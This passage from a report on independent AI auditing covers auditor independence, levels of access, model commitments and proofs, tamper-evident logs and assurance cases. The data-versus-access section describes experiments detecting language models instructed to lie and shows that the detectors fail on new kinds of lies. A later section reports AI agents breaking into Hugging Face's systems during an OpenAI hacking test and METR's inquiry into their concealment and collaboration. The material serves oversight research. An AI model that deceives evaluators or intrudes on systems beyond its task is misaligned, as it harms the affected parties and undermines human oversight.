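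### Capture, side business and later careers

Auditors can also lose their independence gradually, without breaking any rule. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants, that it has too few people for the task, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

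METR's record partly answers the first objection. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, and it told readers about the redactions. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The objection about revocable access still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

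Dependence can also come through the auditor's tools. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, or units of AI use, which METR mostly used to analyse data. If the tokens were for Anthropic's own models, any blind spot in those models could also affect the analysis. Shared blind spots also reduce the value of extra reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that *n* AI reviewers who miss faults with a pairwise correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. A person who repeats the most important checks by hand does not share the models' components, but may still miss the same difficult cases.

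Selling other services to the client is a more familiar threat to an auditor's independence. Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. *Outsider Oversight* cites research finding that financial auditors did worse work when clients had shown interest in buying other services from them later. Banning auditors from selling such services to clients they audit removes this temptation, but the income from auditing must then cover its costs.

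Auditors who work with the same client for a long time gain expertise but also become more lenient. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Yet the evidence for requiring clients to change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn the client's systems from the beginning.

Rules on later employment involve a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. In one example of the danger these rules address, according to a press report that Mowshowitz relates, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Long cooling-off periods would protect against such offers but could drive away people with recent industry experience, who are scarce.

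### Oversight boards and accreditation

Because no single contract can fix all of this, Raji and colleagues propose an AI audit oversight board, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that the United States created after Enron's collapse. The board could be part of a public agency or stand alone. It would monitor auditors, set the expected scope and standards of their work, and discipline those who broke the rules. It would also decide whether to require companies to change auditors periodically and whether to ban auditors from selling them other services. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay.

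The board could also vet auditors before they see confidential systems. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, because academics may favour new questions over those that matter most to the people affected. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, which tends to reduce the supply of auditors and has no clear record of improving quality.

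Training and shared standards should help. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But very detailed standards can also encourage box-ticking.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, already covers one kind of accredited auditor, the bodies that certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to identify and manage threats to their impartiality and forbids them to sell management-system consultancy. Staff who have advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it. The AI standard adds requirements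 on auditors' competence in AI and on how long an audit should take.

Clients still choose and pay their certifiers, which is a potential threat to impartiality under the general standard. The certificate covers only the organisation's procedures, so an employer could hold one while using a tool that unfairly rejects older applicants.

### Legal protection for uninvited auditors

Auditors without a client avoid most of these conflicts but face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. The German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its study of Instagram, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. Even a weak legal claim can stop a small organisation's audit if the organisation cannot afford to defend itself.

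In the United States, researchers also worried that creating test accounts or collecting data automatically could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Sandvig, Wilson and others challenged the law so that they could test job websites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal court concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close the researchers' accounts.

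A safe harbour would protect auditors who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Companies could do this immediately, but a company that writes its own promise can also decide who counts as acting in good faith. Raji and colleagues would instead let professional standards define the limited conditions under which an auditor is liable. An auditor could lose her accreditation for selling an auditee's information to competitors, using its data for other purposes or neglecting security.

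A safe harbour from lawsuits would help auditors most with systems that anyone can query. Made-up applications sent to test hiring tools take up recruiters' time and could displace real candidates, so the safe harbour would need to limit their number and require auditors to withdraw them before the employer offers anyone an interview.

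## Getting access and confirming that the audited system is the one in use

Even an independent auditor needs enough access to answer the audit's questions, and she needs to know that the system she tests is the one used to score real applicants or patients.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs of her choice and see the outputs. With white-box access, she can also read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input), and she can fine-tune it, meaning train it further to see what changes. Grey-box access lies between the two, for example when she sees a raw score as well as the final rating.

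Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as documentation, source code, training data, deployment records and the results of internal tests. It is independent of the other levels of access. An auditor could have every design document for a model she cannot query, or have the weights without knowing which employers use the model.

| Question about a hiring tool | Access that can answer it |
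|---|---|
| Does the rating change if only the graduation year changes? | Black-box |
| Does the model infer age from the résumé internally? | White-box |
| Did older applicants receive lower ratings last year? | Outside-the-box: decision logs and ages |
| Why did the vendor choose this prediction target? | Outside-the-box: design documents and staff |
| Do recruiters open résumés rated "fair"? | Outside-the-box: usage logs and interviews |

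Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always get at least black-box access. Training data and training code are weaker evidence of how a system behaves, because the same data and code can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Queries test the specific model that people will face. They also let an auditor try cases that have not come up yet and reuse the same test after the vendor changes the model's design.

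Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot learn from queries what developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have asked about that weight much earlier.

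### Why queries may not be enough

Casper and colleagues think that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. The auditor's choice of queries also affects the result. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

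An auditor who can only query a system also can't examine its parts separately. If a hiring tool rejects some applicants by a fixed rule before the model scores anyone, an auditor who sees only final ratings may attribute the rule's effects to the model. Even when she finds a fault, the outputs give her little help in locating its cause. Explanations built from queries alone can also mislead her, as the later section on explanations discusses.

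White-box access can also support stronger conclusions. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. By querying the chatbot, she can collect conversations and look for pandering, but finding none proves little about the conversations she did not try. With access to the model's activations, she can train a classifier to tell from them whether a user has described himself as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably does not retain the information it would need to pander. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still developing.

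Much of their evidence comes from image classifiers and large language models, and from searches for worst-case behaviour. It applies less well to a credit score with a dozen inputs, where an auditor can query a large share of the realistic combinations. For decisions about people, their argument for outside-the-box access often matters more than their argument for access to weights. Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, needed patients' health records to show that the hospital algorithm had a bad target, because they could not have learned from its weights who was sick.

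### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have three main objections to deeper access. Competitors could copy a product if its design leaked, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Sharing audit data could expose personal information, such as résumés or medical records. Leaked weights could also help attackers find weaknesses or misuse the model. Some laws take account of these concerns. California's privacy act, for example, states that its risk assessment rules do not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

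Black-box access carries some of the same risks as access to a model's internals, since outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. Refusing access to internals therefore does not remove the danger, and companies have an interest in exaggerating it. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

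Some proposed safeguards would let an auditor analyse a model without taking a copy away. The auditor could run tests through an interface on the company's servers, or develop them on a mock model and mock data and then submit them to run on the real ones. These interfaces need careful design because some harmless-looking values can let someone reconstruct the weights. The company should be able to object to a particular request, but someone else should decide whether the objection is sound.

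Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long relied on site visits and has more than 300 inspectors who examine nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements with real penalties add a legal barrier to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another. This is plausible, but they give no data on leaks from either group.

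Privacy calls for a different solution, because the usual ways of anonymising data can spoil an audit. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits of group disparities under different privacy measures. One question of this kind is whether a parole tool recommends release more often for White defendants than for others. They found that:

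- **Aggregate statistics** can stay accurate even with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals. But the auditor cannot regroup people or investigate why a disparity exists.
- **Reduced individual records**, with some of the data left out, can make disparities look smaller than they are.
- **Synthetic data**, which imitate the real records, also tend to hide disparities.

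An auditor should therefore be wary when a deployer offers a synthetic dataset and asks her to certify equal treatment. A large disparity in poor data still deserves attention, since the errors in these simulations mostly made disparities look smaller. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing at least aggregate statistics and giving auditors complete records in a secure data environment, where they can run analyses without taking the records out.

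### How far data can replace access

Auditors may lack data and computing power as well as access, though arguments about access usually consider only access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform the task. They varied how many queries or transcripts the probe could use, how many parameters it had (their measure of computing power), and how much access it had to the model's internals. They ran each combination 64 times.

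A neural network passes its input through a series of hidden layers before producing an output. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the final answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities, and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, one of which showed which of two groups each case belonged to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, meaning the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, from 4 to 100 queries. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, or 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifiers' internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access probably helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's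 outputs, so it can be calculated from outputs alone.

**Detecting manipulated answers.** In this test, a dishonest developer receives one input but reports the model's response to another, for which the model makes the opposite prediction. The researchers built 1,500 more classifiers and chose substitutes that resembled the original input and had a similarly confident score. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

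With only the model's predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters the probe had. Adding the raw score raised it by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is still weak, although it includes settings with only one query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Cruder cheating was much easier to catch. When the researchers simply picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the raw scores were close to zero, which made the manipulation detectable almost every time.

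**Detecting lies.** The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is a city, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average AUROC figures for the largest probe:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
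|---|---|---|
| Question and reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Access to deeper layers added very little more. For Mistral, the smallest of the four models, however, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035 at any access level.

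The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose, picked a wrong answer to a dangerous question, or falsely described their own character. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong answers to dangerous questions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more of the original lies made average performance on new ones slightly worse whenever the probe had access to hidden layers. The probes may have learned to detect that a model had been told to lie, rather than the lie itself. An auditor who reports a lie detector's score should therefore state which kinds of lies it was tested on.

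More data can replace deeper access when the outputs are enough to answer the audit's question. This is the case in many audits of hiring, lending and benefits, where the criterion concerns who received what. Suppose that about half the people in each of two groups get a favourable rating. To estimate the gap between the groups to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs random samples of about 2,100 people from each group, but she doesn't need the model's weights. If the vendor refuses to open the model, she can reasonably ask for more complete records instead.

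The exchange fails when she doubts the outputs themselves, because collecting more unverified predictions does not make them more trustworthy. For lie detection, the exchange works only partly, and the results differ by model. The exact figures will not apply to a real hiring tool, since the fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny classifiers on synthetic data. Another method might also outperform these probes with the same resources. The study did not vary access to documents, training data or staff, which can matter more than access to hidden layers for explaining why a system behaves as it does.

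### An inquiry on narrow terms

Access also depends on time, scope and who selects the records. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them on a hacking test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, then examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in detail.

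The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions: the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, its planned remedies, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry would cover.

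The researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. As in its earlier risk report, METR said that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions.

Within these limits, the access was substantial. The researchers read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used a shared message board. To test the coverage, METR drew 100 messages at random from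 the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

Auditors of hiring or benefits systems can use the same check. If a deployer supplies a file of last year's decisions, the auditor can take a random sample of applicants from another source, such as the email system that sends rejections, and check that they appear in the file. The inquiry also had a narrow scope, which better data could not fix. The inquiry provides good evidence of what the agents did that week, but almost none of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

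### Donated data and Article 40

An auditor without the company's cooperation can ask the people affected to donate their own records. In the European Union, data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, which they can pass on. In 2018, for example, the OpenSCHUFA campaign asked people in Germany to request their files from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, and donate them for analysis.

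Donated records can reveal errors that a company would not volunteer, but donors are self-selected. People who suspect unfair treatment are more likely to take part, and those who never learned that an algorithm scored them will not. The auditor can therefore say that a problem exists among donors, but not how common it is in the population. She also has to protect the records, since a credit file easily identifies someone.

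Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger means of getting data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the application, it requires the platform to provide the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on fundamental rights, or the platform's measures against those risks. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

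The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides, so the platform cannot simply refuse as it could if access were voluntary. A separate provision covers data that are already public on the platform, and non-profit organisations can use it too.

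Most systems that decide about jobs, loans or care fall outside Article 40. LinkedIn is on the EU's list of very large platforms, so researchers could seek data on how it distributes job advertisements. They could not use the article to examine an employer's résumé screening software. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's AI Act gives researchers and civil society no comparable access to data. The paper calls on lawmakers to add such access, at least for high-risk systems, and to open the platform data to journalists and campaign groups.

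### Matching the audited model to live decisions

Even extensive access to a model doesn't help if the deployer uses a different one. The mismatch may be deliberate, but it can also have innocent causes. A vendor may update the model a month after the audit, one employer may still run an older version, or the test copy may lack a filter that the live system applies.

A cryptographic commitment fixes which model the auditor examined. The vendor combines the model file with a secret random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same one. The vendor hands over the string before the audit begins. If the vendor later reveals the file and the random number, anyone can recompute the string and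 confirm that it matches. Until then, the string reveals nothing useful about the model. The commitment should also cover the code that prepares the inputs, the rating thresholds and any fixed rules, since changing any of these can alter a decision even if the model stays the same.

A commitment alone does not establish which file the live system loads. To find out, the auditor can recompute a sample of real decisions:

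1. The deployer commits to its complete log of decisions for a period, with the inputs and scores.
2. The auditor then picks entries at random. Because the log is already fixed, the deployer cannot tidy up the ones she chooses.
3. She runs the committed system on the logged inputs, in a secure room if necessary.
4. She compares the results with the logged scores, and allows only for rounding differences that both sides agreed on beforehand.

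If another model made a share *p* of the decisions, the probability that an auditor finds none of that model's decisions in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2% and 150 checks, this is 0.98^150, or about 0.048, so she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. She needs about 150 checks whether the log holds ten thousand decisions or ten million. If the share were 0.5%, she would need about 600 checks for the same chance.

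If all 150 match, she can say with roughly 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of decisions came from another model. For an employer with 100,000 applicants, another model could still have decided almost 2,000 applications.

The calculation also assumes that checking a decision made by the other model always reveals a mismatch. Suppose both models give the same rating to 90% of applicants. Only 0.2% of all decisions would then show a mismatch, and 150 checks would have just a 26% chance of finding one. She would need about 1,500 checks to restore the 95% chance. Comparing raw scores to several decimal places largely avoids this problem, because two different models seldom produce exactly the same number. She should also sample each site or employer separately if one might be running its own version, since a small site could contribute only one or two cases to an overall sample.

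### Proofs that keep the model secret

Recomputation requires someone outside the company to run the model. If the vendor will not allow this, it could offer a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor might prove, for instance, that the committed model rated a particular résumé "fair", while keeping the weights secret. However, producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

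ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), lets a model's owner commit to the training data and weights, prove that the model was trained on those data, and prove that its answers to an auditor's questions are correct. The proofs for one image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small images, cost $2,417. With an older method that also hides the data, the network traffic alone would have cost $475,234. But that classifier is tiny by current standards, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work on proofs of training as still at the stage of formal definitions and prototypes.

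Proofs about a finished model's fairness take less computation. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets the public verify the fairness of a fully connected neural network, one of the simpler designs, while its weights stay confidential. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) works on much larger models. It proves a mathematical limit on a model's unfairness, which avoids having to prove the model's output for one person after another. Producing a proof for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. That would be negligible in an annual audit of a hiring tool, though the largest language models are thousands of times bigger.

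A certificate for a model in the vendor's files does not show that the vendor uses that model. *OATH* (2024) addresses this by involving the clients who query the system. After the vendor has certified the model, the auditor receives commitments to live queries and to the answers clients received. She can later demand proof that a sample of those answers came from the certified model and were fair, without seeing the queries. As with the 150 recomputed decisions, the sample does not have to keep growing with the total number of answers. OATH ran 1,343 times faster than earlier fairness proofs for neural networks and worked on models with tens of millions of parameters.

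An auditor can also use attested hardware to confirm which model is producing the live scores. Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter while a program runs there. The chip signs a statement, or attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded, and the auditor compares this with the commitment. The model runs as ordinary software, without a mathematical proof for every step, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way around the protection.

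*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares these options and recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only the cryptography and keep evidence that others can recheck. For a continuous stream of decisions, it recommends proofs on a sample, or attested hardware if everyone trusts the chip. For most employers and public agencies today, random recomputation in a secure room is probably the sensible choice, because it needs no cryptography beyond a hash and an auditor can explain it to a judge.

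None of these methods can show that the test data represent the people the system affects. A vendor could choose 5,000 applicants for whom its model treats older and younger people alike, and then produce a valid proof of equal treatment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) identifies this weakness in several fairness proofs, including OATH's certification stage when the vendor supplies the data. OATH can instead rely on live queries, which are harder to fake. In other systems, the auditor should choose the test data or draw them at random from the committed log.

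The inputs can also be wrong before the model receives them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* notes that a complete audit needs separate checks that the data are valid and that the software prepared them correctly. If résumé-reading software drops the last page of every long application, the model may still process the remaining text as the vendor promised, and the proof will be valid. A proof also can't make up for a badly chosen criterion, such as predicted cost in the hospital algorithm.

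## Checking the record of risks and mitigations

Once the auditor knows that she is testing the live system, she can ask what the vendor and deployer already knew about its risks and what they did about them. She should be able to find both answers in their records. She can also use the records to decide where to test, and a missing record can itself be a finding. Missing records limited an audit in Barcelona, for example (see the section on people and procedures).

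### Which records to ask for

| Record | What it must contain | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where the data came from, whom they cover, who labelled them, known gaps | Whether the people in the data resemble those the system now scores |
| Model card | Version, intended uses, the target it predicts, accuracy for each relevant group | Whether the deployer uses the model for its stated purpose |
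| Risk register | Each risk, who would suffer, its estimated size, the mitigation, the residual risk and who accepted it | Whether the mitigations exist and someone is responsible for them |
| Test reports | Version, data, method, the pass mark set beforehand, all results including failures | Whether a failed test led to a change |
| Change history | What changed, when and why, who approved it, which tests they repeated | Whether anyone tested the live version |
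| Decision log | Time, model version, inputs, score, what the human did, the outcome | Error rates, and how often staff followed the score |
| Incident records | Complaints, appeals and failures, with causes and responses | Whether the risk register missed something that has already happened |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for AI training data, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. The vendor usually holds these documents, while the deployer holds most of the decision logs and appeals, so an auditor who asks only one party will get an incomplete record.

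Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what providers of high-risk systems must document. These include most systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The provider must describe the system's purpose and versions, its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise. The file must also cover the origin and preparation of the training data, human oversight, expected accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable risks, the risk management system, later changes and the plan for monitoring after sale. Someone responsible must date and sign the test reports. Under these rules, the maker of the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have had to record that it predicted cost and explain why.

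Under the Act, a provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, but the minimum for automatically generated logs is only six months. An auditor who wants to examine last year's decisions may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the logs. She should ask for the logs to be preserved as soon as she is appointed, before the parties negotiate anything else.

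An auditor should not assume that an outsider has already read the risk file. Verma and colleagues describe how notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU states designate to assess products, check technical documentation and risk management. But for systems that decide about jobs, credit or benefits, the EU AI Act generally lets the provider carry out the assessment itself.

### Logs that reveal later changes

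A deployer that controls its own log could edit an embarrassing entry before the auditor arrives. A hash chain makes this detectable. The software runs each new entry through a hash function together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*(*n*) = H(*h*(*n* − 1), entry *n*)

Suppose entry 4,000 shows that a caseworker stopped someone's benefits without opening the file, and a manager later changes "not opened" to "opened". The stored hash of entry 4,000 no longer matches its contents. If the manager replaces that hash, the hash of entry 4,001 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

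Someone who alters an entry can recalculate all the later hashes in seconds, so a chain that never leaves the deployer's servers protects very little. The deployer also has to send the latest hash to someone else, such as the auditor or a regulator, perhaps every evening. A rewritten chain will not match the hashes the recipient holds. The first mismatch shows the day of the altered entry, because the hashes sent before that day still match.

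The chain cannot reveal changes to entries added since the deployer last sent a hash to an outside party. It also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, or whether some decisions were never logged. The auditor should therefore compare the number of entries with an independent count, such as letters sent or payments stopped. Data protection law may also require the deployer to delete someone's details, which would break a chain that contained them. The usual solution is to store the details elsewhere and put only a hash of the details combined with a random number in the chain. The deployer can then delete the details and the number without breaking the chain.

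### How an internal audit produces the records

Useful records seldom exist unless producing them was somebody's job while the team was building the system. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an internal audit for this purpose, which a company carries out before launch. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** The auditors review the intended use, the company's stated principles and the harm the system could do.
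2. **Mapping:** They work out who is building the system and whom it affects, interview staff, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. This engineering method lists the ways each part could fail and what would happen if it did.
3. **Collecting artefacts:** They go through a checklist of required documents, including datasheets and model cards.
4. **Testing:** They try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
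5. **Reflection:** They compare the results with the expectations from the first stage, agree on a plan for the remaining risks, and file a history of the design decisions with a summary report.

The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented company, so it offers no evidence of how well the procedure works under commercial pressure. A third-party auditor can use the resulting documents as leads, but she should not adopt their conclusions, since the people who wrote them worked for the organization being audited. The dates are often as informative as the contents. For example, a pass mark that was first recorded a week after the test results is very weak evidence, because it could have been chosen to fit them.

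### From records to an assurance case

Even with good records, the reader must still work out why the risk is acceptable. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, a benefits agency might use a model to flag claims for fraud investigation (all figures in this example are invented).

**Claim.** In the first half of the year, the agency wrongly investigated no more than 150 people per 10,000 claims.

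**Argument.** A caseworker reviews every flag before an investigation starts, and clears enough of the wrong ones to stay within the limit.

**Evidence.** The agency's risk register gives five figures, and each needs its own support:

| Step | Claims | Evidence an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the model | 10,000 | The decision log, matched with the payment system |
| Flagged | 500 | Logged scores and the threshold in force at the time |
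| Flagged wrongly | 350 | A full check of a random sample of flagged claims |
| Wrong flags cleared on review | 210, or 60% | Review records showing who cleared each claim and why |
| Wrongly investigated | 140 | Investigations that found nothing, plus appeals |

The figure of 350 is the hardest to support. When a caseworker clears a claim, nobody investigates it, so the agency never learns whether the flag was wrong. It would have to check a random sample of flagged claims thoroughly, whatever the caseworker thought of them, and preferably without stopping anyone's payments. If it checked 100 of the 500 and found 70 wrong flags, the estimate would be 350, with a 95% confidence interval of about 310 to 390. With 60% of those cleared, between 124 and 156 people would be wrongly investigated. The top of that range is above 150, so the agency needs a larger sample or a less ambitious figure.

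The 60% may also mean less than it seems to. A caseworker who cleared 60% of all flags at random would clear 210 of the wrong ones, as in the register, but also 90 of the 150 correct ones. The register should therefore also record how many correct flags the review cleared. A separate test, covered in the section on mitigations, is needed to check whether the review distinguishes correct flags from wrong ones.

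The agency should say what evidence would show the claim to be false, and where it looked for that evidence. It could check successful appeals and caseworkers' schedules, since a caseworker with two minutes per claim is unlikely to be reading the files. The agency should answer each piece of counter-evidence or change the claim. An auditor should be suspicious if she finds no counter-evidence in the case, because with 350 wrong flags somebody will have complained.

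The last step is to accept the residual risk, which here is 140 people wrongly investigated. The record should name a person with the authority to switch the tool off, and give the date, the version, the figures that person saw, the alternatives they rejected and when the acceptance expires. Suppose the head of the agency signed when the register still contained the prediction that review would clear 90% of wrong flags, leaving 35 people wrongly investigated. She accepted those 35, but nobody has accepted the other 105. At 200,000 claims a year, the agency would wrongly investigate 2,800 people. The register should also describe how an investigation affects people, since a phone call does much less damage than six weeks without money. The auditor can report that no one with the authority to accept 140 wrongful investigations has done so, but can't say that the number is too high unless the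 criterion sets a limit.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

Outsiders have few published procedures for turning records and interviews into an overall judgement. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They call it assurance rather than auditing because it examines how an organisation built a system as well as what the system does, and because it can start before there is anything to deploy.

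The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A responsibility matrix shows who should have been involved at each stage, from the original case for using AI to monitoring after launch. The assessor interviews people in each role and collects data, code, models and documents. For each topic, she then grades the process and the outcome separately as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". For example, if a team never considered how staff do the task today, she grades its process for organisational feasibility as "lagging".

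The system as a whole receives one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and the other three range from failing baseline expectations to meeting best practice. The separate grade for inadequate access is sensible because an organisation cannot earn a better result by withholding its records.

Two members of the research team tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private company had already abandoned, and they interviewed four employees there. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing, and they interviewed seven people there. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

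They found problems that a test of the model would have missed. One leader said the company built the tagging tool because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to find out. Interviews are a poor substitute for records made at the time. Three successive teams had worked on the agency's model, and the same end-user found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago.

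Kim and colleagues also showed the prototype to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Most thought it was sound and easy to learn, though one found it too general and others expected different assessors to reach different judgements. Some people without a technical background struggled with the questions, and the end-user at the housing agency doubted that people seeking housing would understand them. One expert, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for third-party assurance.

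These trials show that the interviews can uncover problems, but not that the grades are right, because the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documents from either organisation. An assessment with so little evidence of outcomes might deserve the lowest grade on the prototype's own scale. The researchers also tested their own design and interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

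### METR's review of a written safety argument

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed assurance cases that any AI company has published. They cover catastrophic risks rather than decisions about people, but an outside review of one shows how much a reader can establish from a written argument.

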